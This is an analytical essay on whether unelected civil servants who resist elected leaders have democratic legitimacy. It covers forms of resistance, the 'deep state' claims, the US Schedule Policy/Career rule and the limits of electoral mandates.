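# The democratic legitimacy of unelected officials who resist elected leaders

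## What official resistance is and why its legitimacy is disputed

Official resistance occurs when people who work for the state knowingly keep their superiors' directions from taking full effect. They may refuse an order openly, or spend six months on a job that needs six days. Its legitimacy is disputed in a democracy because the people giving the orders have usually won an election, or owe their posts to someone who has, and the people resisting have not. Critics hold that a resisting official takes a decision away from the voters. Defenders reply that officials serve the law before they serve any leader, and that a public service willing to carry out any order would endanger the constitution.

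The dispute is old, but in the United States it has recently become a matter of employment law. When the federal government loosened job protections for its policy staff in February 2026, it cited as one reason the president's conclusion that "policy resistance is a significant problem", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026).

### Elected leaders, appointees and career officials

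In a presidential system such as the American one, voters choose the head of the executive for a fixed term, which the legislature can ordinarily cut short only by impeachment. The president then fills about 4,000 posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026), most of them with political appointees, officials whom the elected leader chooses and who normally leave with that leader. More than two million others work below them, nearly all of them career officials, whom agencies hire on merit and who stay when the elected leadership changes. Managers have traditionally been able to dismiss career officials only for their conduct or performance, and only through a procedure that ends in a right of appeal.

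In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, voters elect members of parliament rather than the head of government. Whoever can command a majority in parliament becomes prime minister, and may lose the office between elections if that support goes. Ministers also come mostly from parliament. They bring in few political appointees, little more than a hundred special advisers in total, whose jobs end when their minister's does. Almost everyone else, including the permanent secretary at the head of each department, is a career official who works for whichever party governs. A new British minister therefore inherits nearly the whole department from the previous government, whereas a new American president replaces several layers of management.

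In the United States, the line between career officials and political appointees has started to blur. On 3 June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a class of employees who can be removed at will. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, went through the 229-page list of posts and found mostly managers, but also budget analysts, lawyers and, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, epidemiologists and physicians. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, agencies must still broadly follow competitive hiring standards for these posts. These employees are therefore hired as career officials but can be dismissed almost as easily as appointees. Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the change in court.

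Courts have also not settled how far a president could go without any such scheme. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although Congress had protected them from dismissal without cause. Gillian Metzger, a scholar of administrative law, remarked in the ABA Journal that the majority named no exception for civil service protections. The administration has meanwhile dismissed some career staff by citing Article II directly, the part of the Constitution that vests executive power in the president. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that theory in October, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. By early December another judge had let an immigration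 judge's challenge to a similar dismissal go ahead, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).

All this bears on resistance for a simple reason: officials whom nobody can easily dismiss can afford to resist.

### What counts as resistance

Resistance is any act by which an official knowingly keeps a superior's direction from taking full effect. This excludes a clerk losing a file by accident, or an agency having too few staff to do what the minister wants. It also excludes anything an official does before a decision is made, so an official who argues fiercely against a plan, loses, and then carries it out has not resisted.

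Some scholars define resistance differently. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, includes even the ordinary friction of a large organisation. That suits a study of what slows presidents down, but unintended friction raises no question about anybody's right to cause it. Shinar (2013), in *Dissenting from Within*, requires a motive to resist, and accepts the awkward consequence that two officials can behave identically while only one is resisting.

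The forms differ in how much the superior can see and in how the law treats them.

| Form | What the official does | Open or hidden | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | Puts an objection in writing, then carries out the order | Open | Lawful |
| Resignation | Leaves instead of carrying out the order | Open | Lawful for civilians |
| Refusal | Declines the order and stays in post | Open | Lawful if the order would require a breach of law; otherwise grounds for dismissal |
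| Literal over-compliance | Applies every rule so exactly that the work stalls | Half hidden | Lawful on its face |
| Delay | Works slowly, or lets the matter drop | Usually hidden | Can be misconduct, but hard to prove |
| Leaking | Passes information to the press, legislators or interest groups | Usually hidden | Anything from protected whistleblowing to a crime |
| Sabotage | Damages or falsifies the work | Hidden | Unlawful |

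Recorded dissent and resignation are borderline cases of resistance. An objection on file does not by itself stop a leader's plan, and a resignation stops it only if no one else will do the job or if the departure embarrasses the leader into reconsidering. Whether resistance is open is also a separate question from whether it is lawful. Refusal hides nothing and can get an official dismissed, while over-compliance may break no rule. Yet a leader can overrule a refusal, reassign the work or complain to the public, whereas no one can answer a delay that looks like ordinary slowness.

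Jennifer Nou, a law professor at the University of Chicago, compiled a catalogue of tactics just after the November 2016 election. Nou, in *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, lists six that American civil servants had already used, and calls the list descriptive, not prescriptive:

- Slowing down. Staff at the federal food-stamp agency disliked President Reagan's cuts, and one recalled doing what was technically required while declining to argue for the policy.
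- Building a record. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff helped compile over 600 pages on legal routes to regulating greenhouse gases, under an administrator who prefaced the document with his own doubts.
- Leaking. Mark Felt of the FBI fed the *Washington Post* information about the Nixon administration's illegalities.
- Enlisting allies inside government, such as inspectors general, who have legal authority to investigate fraud and abuse in their agencies.
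- Suing the agency, as immigration officers did over President Obama's directives on undocumented immigrants.
- Resigning, as several Food and Drug Administration staff did when the Obama White House overruled them on an emergency contraceptive.

The catalogue includes some acts that are not resistance in the strict sense and omits others that are, such as open refusal, over-compliance and sabotage. Building a record before a decision is persuasion, even when it is unwelcome, and a lawsuit by itself only hands the question to a judge. The food-stamp employee is a hard case, because the employee complied if the superior wanted claims processed under the new rules, but not if the superior wanted someone to promote the policy.

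Nou also points out that resisters have suffered demotion, transfer and exclusion from later decisions, and suggests that such penalties may deter some resistance, so that what remains is more often a sign of real trouble. This seems right for refusals and lawsuits, but much less convincing for quiet delay, which may bring the official no penalty.

### Why resistance persists

Shinar argues that resistance is "pervasive and unavoidable", basing this mainly on how governments work and using cases as illustration. Officials have to interpret rules and act on them. They see themselves as serving some public purpose, and sooner or later an instruction will conflict with it. Hierarchy is supposed to deal with this, but a hierarchy large enough to run a modern state has to divide into units, which develop loyalties and habits of their own that superiors can only partly observe. The structure meant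 to secure compliance therefore also gives officials room to evade it.

His main example from inside an agency is the EPA under Reagan. The agency's enforcement rose in the year after the inauguration, against the new administration's wishes. It fell by about 23 percent in 1982, when the budget cut operating funds by 24 percent and clean-air staff by 31 percent. Officials leaked to the press, Congress called agency officials to testify more than seventy times in ten months, and Reagan's administrator, Anne Gorsuch, resigned in 1983. Enforcement then rose by half, to above its level under President Carter.

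These figures show that the agency was hard to redirect. They are weaker evidence of resistance in Shinar's sense, since enforcement counts don't measure motive, and the jump after 1983 came under a new administrator whom Reagan himself had chosen. Shinar's category also includes elected officials, such as the San Francisco mayor who had marriage licences issued to same-sex couples in 2004 despite a state statute. He also cites a finding that suggests resistance is uncommon, which is that no federal agency defied or evaded a Supreme Court ruling between 1953 and 1990. The argument does establish that officials will always have the opportunity to resist. Better management can make resistance rarer, but a democracy will still have to decide which resistance to tolerate.

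### Three meanings of legitimacy

People who call an act of resistance illegitimate may mean that the law does not permit it (legal validity), that the public does not accept it (which opinion surveys can measure), or that the official had no democratic right to do it. The last meaning concerns democratic legitimacy, which is the right to exercise public power that comes from being authorised by the people and accountable to them.

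Public acceptance, legal validity and democratic legitimacy can diverge sharply. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, officials across the American South defied the decision. Shinar cites a figure that 64 percent of Southerners supported strict segregation, so the defiance had wide public acceptance there, but it had no legal validity. And because Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, even the elected politicians who led the defiance had a weak claim to democratic legitimacy over the families whose schools were at stake.

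Most of the dispute about unelected officials concerns the democratic sense, though both sides slide into the other two when it helps them.

### The usurpation argument and the reply from law

A principal is a person or body entitled to direct an official and hold that official to account. In conventional democratic theory, as Fukuyama describes it in *The Problem of the Mad King*, elected politicians are the principals and officials are their agents, who should not substitute their own wishes for those of the politicians. The case against resistance, which can be called the usurpation argument, needs four premises:

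1. Public power is legitimate only if it traces back to the voters' choice.
2. An election gives the winner's directions that authority.
3. The winner is the only one of the official's principals who has it.
4. An official who resists puts a personal will in the place of the winner's.

It follows that the resisting official exercises public power without democratic legitimacy, and takes it from the voters who conferred it.

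In the United States, the majority in *Slaughter* and the White House now both support something close to the first three premises. The majority adopted James Madison's 1789 description of a "chain of dependence", in which officers of every grade depend on the president and the president depends on the community. The White House's June 2026 order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, presents easier removal as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". In Britain the chain must also include parliament, because ministers hold their authority through it.

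However, *Slaughter* is about who may dismiss which officials, and that does not settle what an official should do on receiving an order. The argument depends most on its third and fourth premises, which are also the easiest to doubt. Voters also elect the legislature, and an official who cites a statute at least claims to be following the legislature's will rather than their own.

The opposing argument is that officials are bound first by law. The law creates the official's post, defines its powers, and gives the leader the right to direct the official. A leader who orders what the law forbids exceeds that right, so the order carries no authority, and refusing it takes nothing from the voters. American officials swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. Even the *Slaughter* majority rests presidential control partly on the president's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully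 executed", which is hard to reconcile with ordering officials to break them.

Fukuyama accepts that officials ordinarily have a duty to obey orders, except criminal ones. He then asks which other orders an official may resist, but gives no general rule.

### Four test orders

Four versions of one example can illustrate the disagreement. In each, a newly elected leader tells a benefits agency to stop paying a group of recipients, and only the circumstances differ.

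- Order A is lawful but unwise. The statute leaves the leader free to decide whether this group receives payments, and the agency's staff expect the cut to cost more in emergency care than it saves.
- Order B is lawful but gravely unjust. The statute gives the leader the same freedom, but the recipients have no other income and some will lose their homes or go hungry.
- Order C is of disputed legality. The statute allows the agency to end payments for "good cause", the leader's lawyers and the agency's lawyers disagree about whether such cause exists, and no court has ruled.
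- Order D is forbidden. A clear statute requires the payments, or a court has already ordered the agency to continue them.

Read literally, the usurpation argument condemns resistance to all four orders, because none of its premises refers to law. A more careful version limits the second premise to lawful directions. This version no longer condemns resistance to order D, but little else changes. The reply from law does not justify resisting A or B, since nothing unlawful has happened. Anyone who thinks B is different from A needs a moral reason, because the statute does not provide one.

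The two sides disagree most directly over Order C, where each can say that it is upholding the law. Shinar's point about interpretation applies to both, since officials who hate the cut will tend to be persuaded by the legal case against it, and the leader's lawyers by the case for it. Waiting for a judge does not avoid the choice, because in the meantime the agency either pays or does not. If it stops, people go without money they may be owed, but if it continues, the government spends money it may never recover, against the instructions of the person voters have just elected.

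## The "deep state" accusation

The fourth premise of the usurpation argument, that officials who resist are following their own will, is largely a factual claim. In American politics, people usually make that claim by speaking of a "deep state". They use the phrase for at least three things: a secret conspiracy, a security establishment that outlasts every president, and an ordinary career workforce that leans towards one party and obstructs the other. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, although politicians often treat it that way.

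### From Turkey to the United States

"Deep state" translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, a name for suspected networks of army officers, intelligence agents, police and gangsters who broke the law to protect the republic from Kurdish separatists, leftists and Islamists. The best evidence for such networks came from a car crash near the town of Susurluk in November 1996. The crash killed a senior police official and a fugitive ultranationalist gunman who was carrying official identity papers. They had been travelling with a member of parliament.

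Turkey also shows how the accusation can go wrong. From 2008 prosecutors tried hundreds of officers, journalists and academics accused of belonging to a deep-state network called Ergenekon, and in 2013 a court convicted most of them. An appeal court overturned the verdicts in 2016. The retrial ended in 2019 with acquittals on the main charge, because prosecutors had not shown that the organisation existed.

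American writers began using the term in the 2010s, at first mainly to discuss secrecy and surveillance. Ingber's early examples include a 2013 book on the "government secrecy industry" and a newspaper column by Peggy Noonan from the same year. From 2017, President Trump and his supporters applied the term much more widely, to career officials who obstructed the administration. Trump published a plan to "dismantle the deep state" in March 2023, and PolitiFact (2026) rated the promise kept after the government loosened job protections for policy staff.

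The share of Americans who say they believe in a deep state depends on how pollsters word the question. In March 2018, Monmouth University found that 63 percent of Americans were not familiar with the term. When interviewers described a group of unelected government and military officials who secretly manipulate national policy, 74 percent said it probably or definitely existed, though only 27 percent chose "definitely". In a December 2020 NPR/Ipsos poll that asked a narrower question, 39 percent agreed that a deep state was working to undermine Trump. Both polls predate Trump's second term, and neither is evidence that a deep state exists.

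### A secret conspiracy

A deep state in the Turkish sense needs secrecy, coordination and enough power to govern in place of the elected leaders. American history has some partial matches. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover spied on Martin Luther King Jr. and held damaging information over politicians. The Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels, fits less well than it appears to. National Security Council staff ran it from inside the White House, evading Congress while advancing the president's policy.

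The main recent evidence cited for a "deep state" is the FBI's investigation of links between Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap a former campaign adviser, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the case. In 2023 John Durham, a special counsel, was more critical, concluding that the FBI had lacked the evidence to justify a full investigation, but he charged no one with a wider plot. The FBI's failures were serious misconduct against a political campaign, but they do not amount to a hidden body running the state. Several of the officials who later shielded the investigation from the president, such as Jeff Sessions and Rod Rosenstein,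 were Trump appointees.

Leaks are also poor evidence of a conspiracy. Ingber's Just Security essay *Bureaucratic Resistance and the Deep State Myth*, written during the Ukraine affair that led to Trump's first impeachment, contrasts them with J. Edgar Hoover's methods. Blackmail works only while the information stays secret, whereas a leak works by making it public. This seems right as an argument against a conspiracy, though a leaker can still wreck a lawful plan that voters would have accepted.

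### A security establishment that outlasts presidents

In *National Security and Double Government* (2015), Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, asks why President Obama kept so much of George W. Bush's security policy after campaigning against much of it. He bases his answer on Walter Bagehot, who argued in 1867 that Britain had "dignified" institutions to attract the public's loyalty and "efficient" ones that did the governing. In Glennon's version, Congress, the presidency and the courts are the dignified institutions, while the governing is done by a network of several hundred managers in the military, intelligence and diplomatic agencies, which grew out of President Truman's reorganisation of 1947.

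Security managers can gain influence over elected politicians without any plot. A manager may be ruined by missing an attack but faces few consequences for overstating a threat, so managers lean towards caution and more capability. Elected politicians face the same risk of blame and have less information, so they defer to the managers.

The continuity is real, and Ingber accepts that the permanent bureaucracy contributes a lot to it. But the same continuity would result whether officials blocked a president, officials persuaded one, or Congress blocked one. In January 2009, Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison. Friction inside the executive branch slowed the plan, and Congress then barred the use of federal money to bring detainees to the United States. Presidents can also overrule the network when they are willing to take the blame, as Biden did when he withdrew all troops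 from Afghanistan in 2021 against the advice of senior generals.

Double government also involves less resistance to presidents than the phrase "deep state" suggests. Ingber points out that permanent staff defend and entrench the executive's claims to power, so each president inherits the claims of the last. If Glennon is right, voters have less control over security policy than they think, but often because officials expand the president's power.

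### A workforce that leans one way

The claim about ordinary career officials is the easiest to test. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration data, matching about 1.99 million of 2.94 million employees. Democrats made up about 80 percent of political appointees under Presidents Clinton and Obama and about 30 percent under Bush and Trump. Among career officials, party shares barely depended on who was president. Every president therefore inherits many career officials from the other party.

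Republican presidents inherit more civil servants from the opposing party. Democrats made up about half of the federal workforce and as many as 63 percent of senior executives, compared with about 41 percent of the population, according to *Study finds the cost of partisanship among federal workers* (2021), a press summary of a working paper. The researchers attributed the gap at senior level mostly to education and longer careers. The share of Democrats also varied by agency, from 38 percent of staff at the Department of Transportation to more than 60 percent at the Department of Education. The data exclude the Defense Department and law enforcement officers, so they can't be used to test the claims about a conspiracy or a double government.

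A registered Democrat may of course work hard for a Republican president. To see whether party affects the work itself, the researchers turned to procurement officers, who award and monitor government contracts and whose results are measurable. They studied 15,187 officers and about 1.08 million contracts for services and works between 2004 and 2019. For each contract they calculated:

overrun = (actual cost − initial cost) ÷ initial cost

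They then compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those the officer handled under a president of the other party. This removes differences between careful and careless officers. To remove the effect of anything that touched all officers in a given month, such as a budget squeeze, they used the fact that when the presidency changes parties, officers of one party gain a president of their own party while officers of the other lose one.

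| Outcome | Average | Change when the president is from the officer's party |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun, all contracts | 18.6% of initial cost | 1.1 points lower |
| Cost overrun, contracts of $25,000 or more | 28.2% | 1.8 points lower |
| Cost overrun, smaller contracts | 11.6% | 0.4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Delay, all contracts | 42.4% of planned duration | 0.1 points lower (could be chance) |
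| Delay, contracts planned for 148 days or more | 39.7% | 1.7 points lower |

The average overrun on a $100,000 contract is $18,600, and it rises by about $1,100, or 6 percent, when the officer serves a president of the other party. The 2021 working paper had estimated 8 percent. The effect was about the same size around the Bush–Obama and Obama–Trump transitions, and for officers of both parties.

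Guo Xu, one of the three researchers, took this symmetry as a reason to doubt talk of a deep state. But symmetry only rules out one-sided obstruction, since each party's supporters could be obstructing presidents of the other party. The nature of the work is a better reason for doubt, because an officer who lets a cleaning contract run over budget could hardly expect to defeat a president's agenda. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers got harder contracts or worse promotion prospects when the other party held the presidency. They did find, in a large staff survey, that groups with more Democrats reported more effort and commitment under Democratic presidents. The survey was anonymous, so they estimated party affiliation from sex, minority status and department, and they call the evidence for a "morale effect" suggestive.

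Resistance means knowingly keeping a leader's instruction from taking effect, so an official who works with a little less energy for a president they voted against is not resisting. However, procurement officers don't write policy. An official with strong views on environmental law has more to gain from obstruction, and more opportunity for it, than someone buying office services.

### Reported cases of obstruction

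For policy staff the evidence consists mostly of anecdotes. The largest collection is *Tales from the Swamp*, a report by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Its author, James Sherk, helped to design the first version of the new job category while working in the Trump White House, and its sources are political appointees describing their own career staff. They reported that:

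- Education Department staff produced drafts of politically sensitive regulations, including one on how colleges handle sexual misconduct complaints, that were legally unusable or departed from the department's goals, so appointees wrote most of the text themselves.
- Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division refused to work on a case accusing Yale University of discriminating against Asian-American applicants.
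- Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board cited only the precedents that favoured their preferred position.
- EPA lawyers did not tell appointees about major cases, so appointees followed the agency's litigation through public court filings.
- About a dozen Labor Department staff said they needed a year to draft a priority regulation, which a competent private lawyer could have drafted in two or three weeks.
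- Health department staff altered start dates with marker pens to get new employees past a hiring freeze.

If these accounts are accurate, several describe resistance by any definition, and some of that resistance was hidden. Misleading legal advice is especially hard to defend, because it prevents the appointee from making an informed decision. But the accused officials do not give their side. A draft that an appointee calls unusable may reflect a real disagreement about what the statute allows, and altering start dates looks more like an office protecting its new recruits than like partisanship. The obstruction also sometimes failed. The Education Department issued its regulation in May 2020, and the Justice Department sued Yale that October.

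The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, relies on this report among other sources in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the final rule that created the new category. OPM adds that the Education Department has since confirmed the story about the drafts, though the department did so under the same president. The rule's other examples vary in quality. A former labour board employee's email praising "the brave resistance" of colleagues is fairly direct evidence, but several others only report what employees said they might do.

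In one case, an administrative judge at the federal agency that handles employment discrimination emailed all its staff, refusing to help carry out "illegal executive orders". OPM treats this as defiance based on personal views, while people who commented on the rule treated it as a legal objection. The dispute over Order C has the same form.

OPM and the America First Policy Institute both accept that most career officials carry out the president's policies. They claim that a "significant minority" does not, but neither offers a way to estimate its size.

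### Ingber's reply

Ingber argues that officials have considerable formal authority but much less practical power than people assume, whether those people fear the bureaucracy or hope it will save them. In Ingber's account, both groups overestimate officials' ability to resist and underestimate their right to do so.

Officials' formal authority comes from three accountable sources. Congress gives some decisions directly to agencies or experts, and protects employees who report abuses to inspectors general or to Congress. Courts give weight to what agencies find and how they reach their decisions. Presidents also delegate authority by assigning tasks and setting procedures, which they or their successors can change. An official who insists on such a procedure may frustrate a president while following what Congress or an earlier president provided for.

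Career officials' power is limited in practice. Superiors can reassign their work or remove them, other agencies may disagree with them, and Congress, the courts and the press watch them. Most daily conflict is between agencies rather than between career staff and the president, and career officials are too divided to act as a single force. Ingber thinks they can warn the public about a lawless president but cannot stop one alone.

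Ingber thinks both errors are dangerous. Fear of officials encourages politicians to strip away the officials' protections, which makes the bureaucracy more partisan. Too much faith in officials gives Congress an excuse to do nothing. Ingber believes this happened when members of Congress deferred to the Russia investigation instead of confronting the evidence of foreign interference themselves.

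The reply works well against the conspiracy theory but less well against the reported cases of obstruction, partly because Ingber defines resistance so widely. The definition includes asking questions and arguing with a superior, most of which is authorised. Under a narrower definition, a smaller share of resistance has formal authority. For example, a statute that allows an official to report wrongdoing does not also allow that official to leave out unwelcome precedents, and an official with authority to draft a regulation is not authorised to draft it badly on purpose.

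### How the accusation sustains itself

In *Phantoms of a Beleaguered Republic* (2021), Stephen Skowronek, John Dearborn and Desmond King argue that the idea of the deep state and unitary executive theory reinforce each other. The theory holds that the US Constitution gives the president control of everyone who exercises executive power. American agencies, however, have long answered to Congress, the courts and professional standards as well as to the president. A president who claims sole control will see those other loyalties as insubordination and tighten control. Officials then use statutes, procedures and leaks to defend their work, and the president takes this as proof that the deep state existed all along.

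The rule on job protections is an example. Someone leaked a draft to the press on the day OPM briefed agencies about it, and OPM's final text cites the leak as evidence of resistance. The theory explains why both sides become more suspicious, but not which of them is right about a given order. It also doesn't account for the officials who would obstruct even a president who made no constitutional claims.

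### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

The Trump administration responded by making policy staff easier to dismiss. An October 2020 order created a category called Schedule F, but few agencies acted on it before Trump left office, and President Biden revoked it in January 2021. Trump revived the plan on the first day of his second term, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. OPM published its final rule on 6 February 2026, and the June order then applied the category to posts across the government.

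*Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that employees in these posts can no longer appeal against suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that about 97 percent of the posts are at or above GS-15, the top of the ordinary pay scale. Some agencies acted before the order, including the health department, which had moved hundreds of staff in May (Bogardus, 2026). The president can still add posts to the category, which OPM had earlier estimated might take in 50,000, or 2 percent of the workforce.

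The government gives three main reasons:

- Democratic control. OPM argues that employees exercise executive power only on the president's behalf, and that voters can remove a president but not a career official.
- Poor performance. The White House order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer.
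- History. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced hiring on merit, yet federal employees had no right to appeal against dismissal until Congress gave one to veterans in 1944.

The America First Policy Institute draws a broader conclusion from that history and would make every federal employee removable at will.

About 94 percent of the 40,500 public comments opposed the rule. The comments are not a representative survey, but some of the objections are strong. One commenter wrote that OPM had cited no case in which managers confronted policy resistance and found the existing procedures inadequate. OPM answered that resistance is widespread and that this shows the procedures have failed. That does not follow, because managers may never have tried them.

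Another objection concerns enforcement. The rule bans political loyalty tests, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the aim is to remove people who won't carry out "lawful orders". By that standard, an official who refuses Order D should be safe. But if an agency dismisses the official for refusing it, the official no longer has the right to argue before an independent board that the order was unlawful. Defense One (2026) reported that whistleblower complaints from these employees also now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. An agency may therefore be examining complaints about its own leaders.

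The courts have not yet decided whether the rule will stand. In late October 2026, *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights* (Justice Connection, 2026) announced a brief supporting one of the challenges, which was brought by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation. The brief argues that the rule exposes employees with little real say over policy to dismissal for their political beliefs, and asks for a prompt ruling. The challenges to the rule are separate from the litigation over the "Article II" firings that Wagner reported on.

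### How far the fourth premise holds

The fourth premise is not true of everyone who resists. The official who reported Trump's dealings with Ukraine used a procedure that Congress had created for such reports, and officials who refuse Order D are following a statute or a court. The premise fits much better when the order is lawful and the resistance is hidden. If the appointees' account is right, the Labor Department drafters replaced the election winner's preference with their own, in a way that nobody could easily answer. An official who quietly stalls Order A because the cut seems foolish does the same.

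Even officials who impose their own will may not have partisan motives. OPM itself offers a second explanation, taken from the economist William Niskanen, that officials protect their agency's budget and prestige. A partisan should cooperate with a president of the same party, whereas someone loyal to an agency should resist any president who cuts it. Departures from the EPA tripled after Trump's 2016 victory, and about as many Republicans as Democrats left, which suggests that attachment to the agency's mission mattered at least there. Loyalty to an agency gives officials no better claim to override voters than loyalty to a party does, but if that is their motive, hiring more of the president's supporters might not solve the problem.

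So the premise is true of some resisters, probably a minority of officials, though nobody has counted them. Even for them, the usurpation argument holds only if the election gave the winner authority to issue the particular order they resisted.

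## Whether winning an election gives a mandate that binds officials

An election gives its winner the right to hold an office and, within the law, to direct the people who work under it. Winners usually also claim a mandate, which is authority for the particular policies they campaigned on. Politicians tend to treat the two as the same. When an agency resists, a president will often say that the voters chose the policy, but an official's duty to carry out a lawful instruction does not depend on whether they did.

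The usurpation argument depends only on the right to direct. Its second premise, that an election gives authority to the winner's directions, could be true even if hardly anyone voted for the policy in question. Gerald Ford became president in 1974 without having won a national election for president or vice-president, and officials owed him the same service they had owed Nixon. (His authority still traced back to the voters through Congress, which had confirmed him as vice-president.) In Britain, the House of Lords by convention does not vote down bills that carry out promises in the winning party's manifesto, but civil servants have to work just as hard on policies that were not in the manifesto.

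A mandate would still make resistance harder to excuse. Suppose the leader who issued Order A, the lawful but unwise cut, had campaigned on ending those payments, and most voters had backed the leader for that reason. An official who stalled the order would then be obstructing a decision the voters had made themselves, as well as disobeying a superior. So it matters how often elections produce such decisions.

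### How presidents came to claim mandates

Robert Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, credits the idea of an electoral mandate to Andrew Jackson. Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Bank of the United States in 1832, won re-election, and then told the treasury secretary, William Duane, to remove the government's deposits from the bank. The bank's charter gave that decision to the secretary, and Duane refused. Jackson dismissed him, arguing among other things that the president is "the direct representative of the American people, but the Secretaries are not".

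Earlier presidents had treated Congress as the people's representative. James Polk claimed in 1848 that the president represented the people at least as much as Congress did. In 1908 Woodrow Wilson, still an academic, went further, calling the president's voice "the only national voice in affairs". Since then, as Dahl notes, presidents of both parties have routinely claimed mandates.

The political scientist Julia Azari read about 1,500 presidential communications, from Herbert Hoover to Barack Obama, for *Delivering the People's Message* (2014). Azari's later article *Presidents often claim mandates* reports that presidents began to cite elections more often after Vietnam and Watergate damaged trust in the office, and that they do so especially when they are on the defensive. In 2001 George W. Bush, who had lost the popular vote, told congressional leaders that he had won because he took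 specific stands on important issues. Claiming a mandate appeals to presidents because, as Azari told Michigan Public (2024), it casts their critics as critics of the popular will. But if embattled presidents are the most likely to claim a mandate, the claim is poor evidence that the public supports the policy.

### Dahl's objection

Dahl, who published a version of the argument in 1990 as *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*, breaks the popular theory into four propositions:

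1. An election gives the winner constitutional and legal authority.
2. It reveals which candidate a plurality of voters preferred.
3. It also reveals that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies, and want those policies carried out.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when the president and Congress disagree.

Dahl accepts the first two propositions. The third may be false, and if it is, the fourth has nothing to support it. A ballot doesn't record why a voter chose a candidate, so no president before scientific surveys began in 1940 could have had good evidence for the third proposition. Surveys have made it testable, but the analysis usually appears years after people have settled on what the election meant, and it has seldom supported the winner's claim. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won by landslides, but in Stanley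 Kelley's survey analysis, which Dahl relies on, no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of the winner's major policies as a reason to like the winner or the winner's party. Ronald Reagan won 50.9 percent of the vote in 1980, and many of his voters were mainly voting against Jimmy Carter. Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives won just over half the vote in the same election.

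According to Dahl, an election gives the winner the authority and opportunity to try to get policies adopted "by constitutional means". This doesn't help a resisting official much, because Dahl was defending Congress against presidents, and the criticism doesn't undermine the first proposition, which covers the president's legal authority over subordinates.

### The Ostrogorski paradox

Dahl's doubts are about what voters had in mind, but a mandate can fail even if every voter knows exactly where the parties stand and votes only on that basis. The standard example is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties who wrote around 1900. In it, two parties, X and Y, disagree about three issues, and each voter backs the party they agree with on most of them.

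| Share of voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Party Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Party Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Party Y |
| 40% | X | X | X | Party X |
| **Majority view** | **X (60%)** | **X (60%)** | **X (60%)** | **Party Y (60%)** |

Party Y beats party X by 60 percent to 40, although on each of the three issues, 60 percent of voters prefer X's position. This happens because X's voters agree with X on all three issues, while each of Y's voters agrees with Y on only two. On any given issue, 20 percent of the electorate votes for Y but sides with the 40 percent who vote for X.

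The mismatch can be worse than this. A party can win with the support of a little over half the voters, even if each of them agrees with it on only a little over half the issues. With three issues, voters could oppose its position on every one by almost two to one, and with a large number of issues, by almost three to one.

The example assumes that voters give every issue the same weight, and it does not show how often such a result occurs. But it does show that a programme can win a majority of votes without majority support for each item in it.

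Majority opposition to each of Y's policies doesn't by itself justify officials in blocking them. If issue 1 is the benefits cut, an official who stalls it does what 60 percent of voters want on that issue. But if officials blocked all three of Y's policies for that reason, the government would follow X throughout, and 60 percent of voters would disagree with most of what it did. A majority supports the programme as a whole even though a majority opposes each part, and counting votes can't settle which majority should prevail. A constitution has to do that by giving somebody the decision.

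### The 2024 election

On election night in November 2024, Donald Trump said that America had given him "an unprecedented and powerful mandate". He won 49.8 percent of the popular vote to Kamala Harris's 48.3 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which puts turnout at 63.9 percent, so roughly 32 percent of eligible voters chose him. The result looked more decisive in the electoral college, where he won by 312 votes to 226, or 58 percent of the total, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*.

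Vote shares can't show what voters wanted, so *Did Donald Trump Receive a Mandate for Sweeping Change in 2024?* (2025) also compares the claim of a mandate with opinion polls. It concludes that the public did not see the result as a mandate for sweeping change and opposed most of the major changes that followed. In a Fox News poll shortly before the inauguration, 42 percent of registered voters said Trump's victory was a mandate and 51 percent said it was not.

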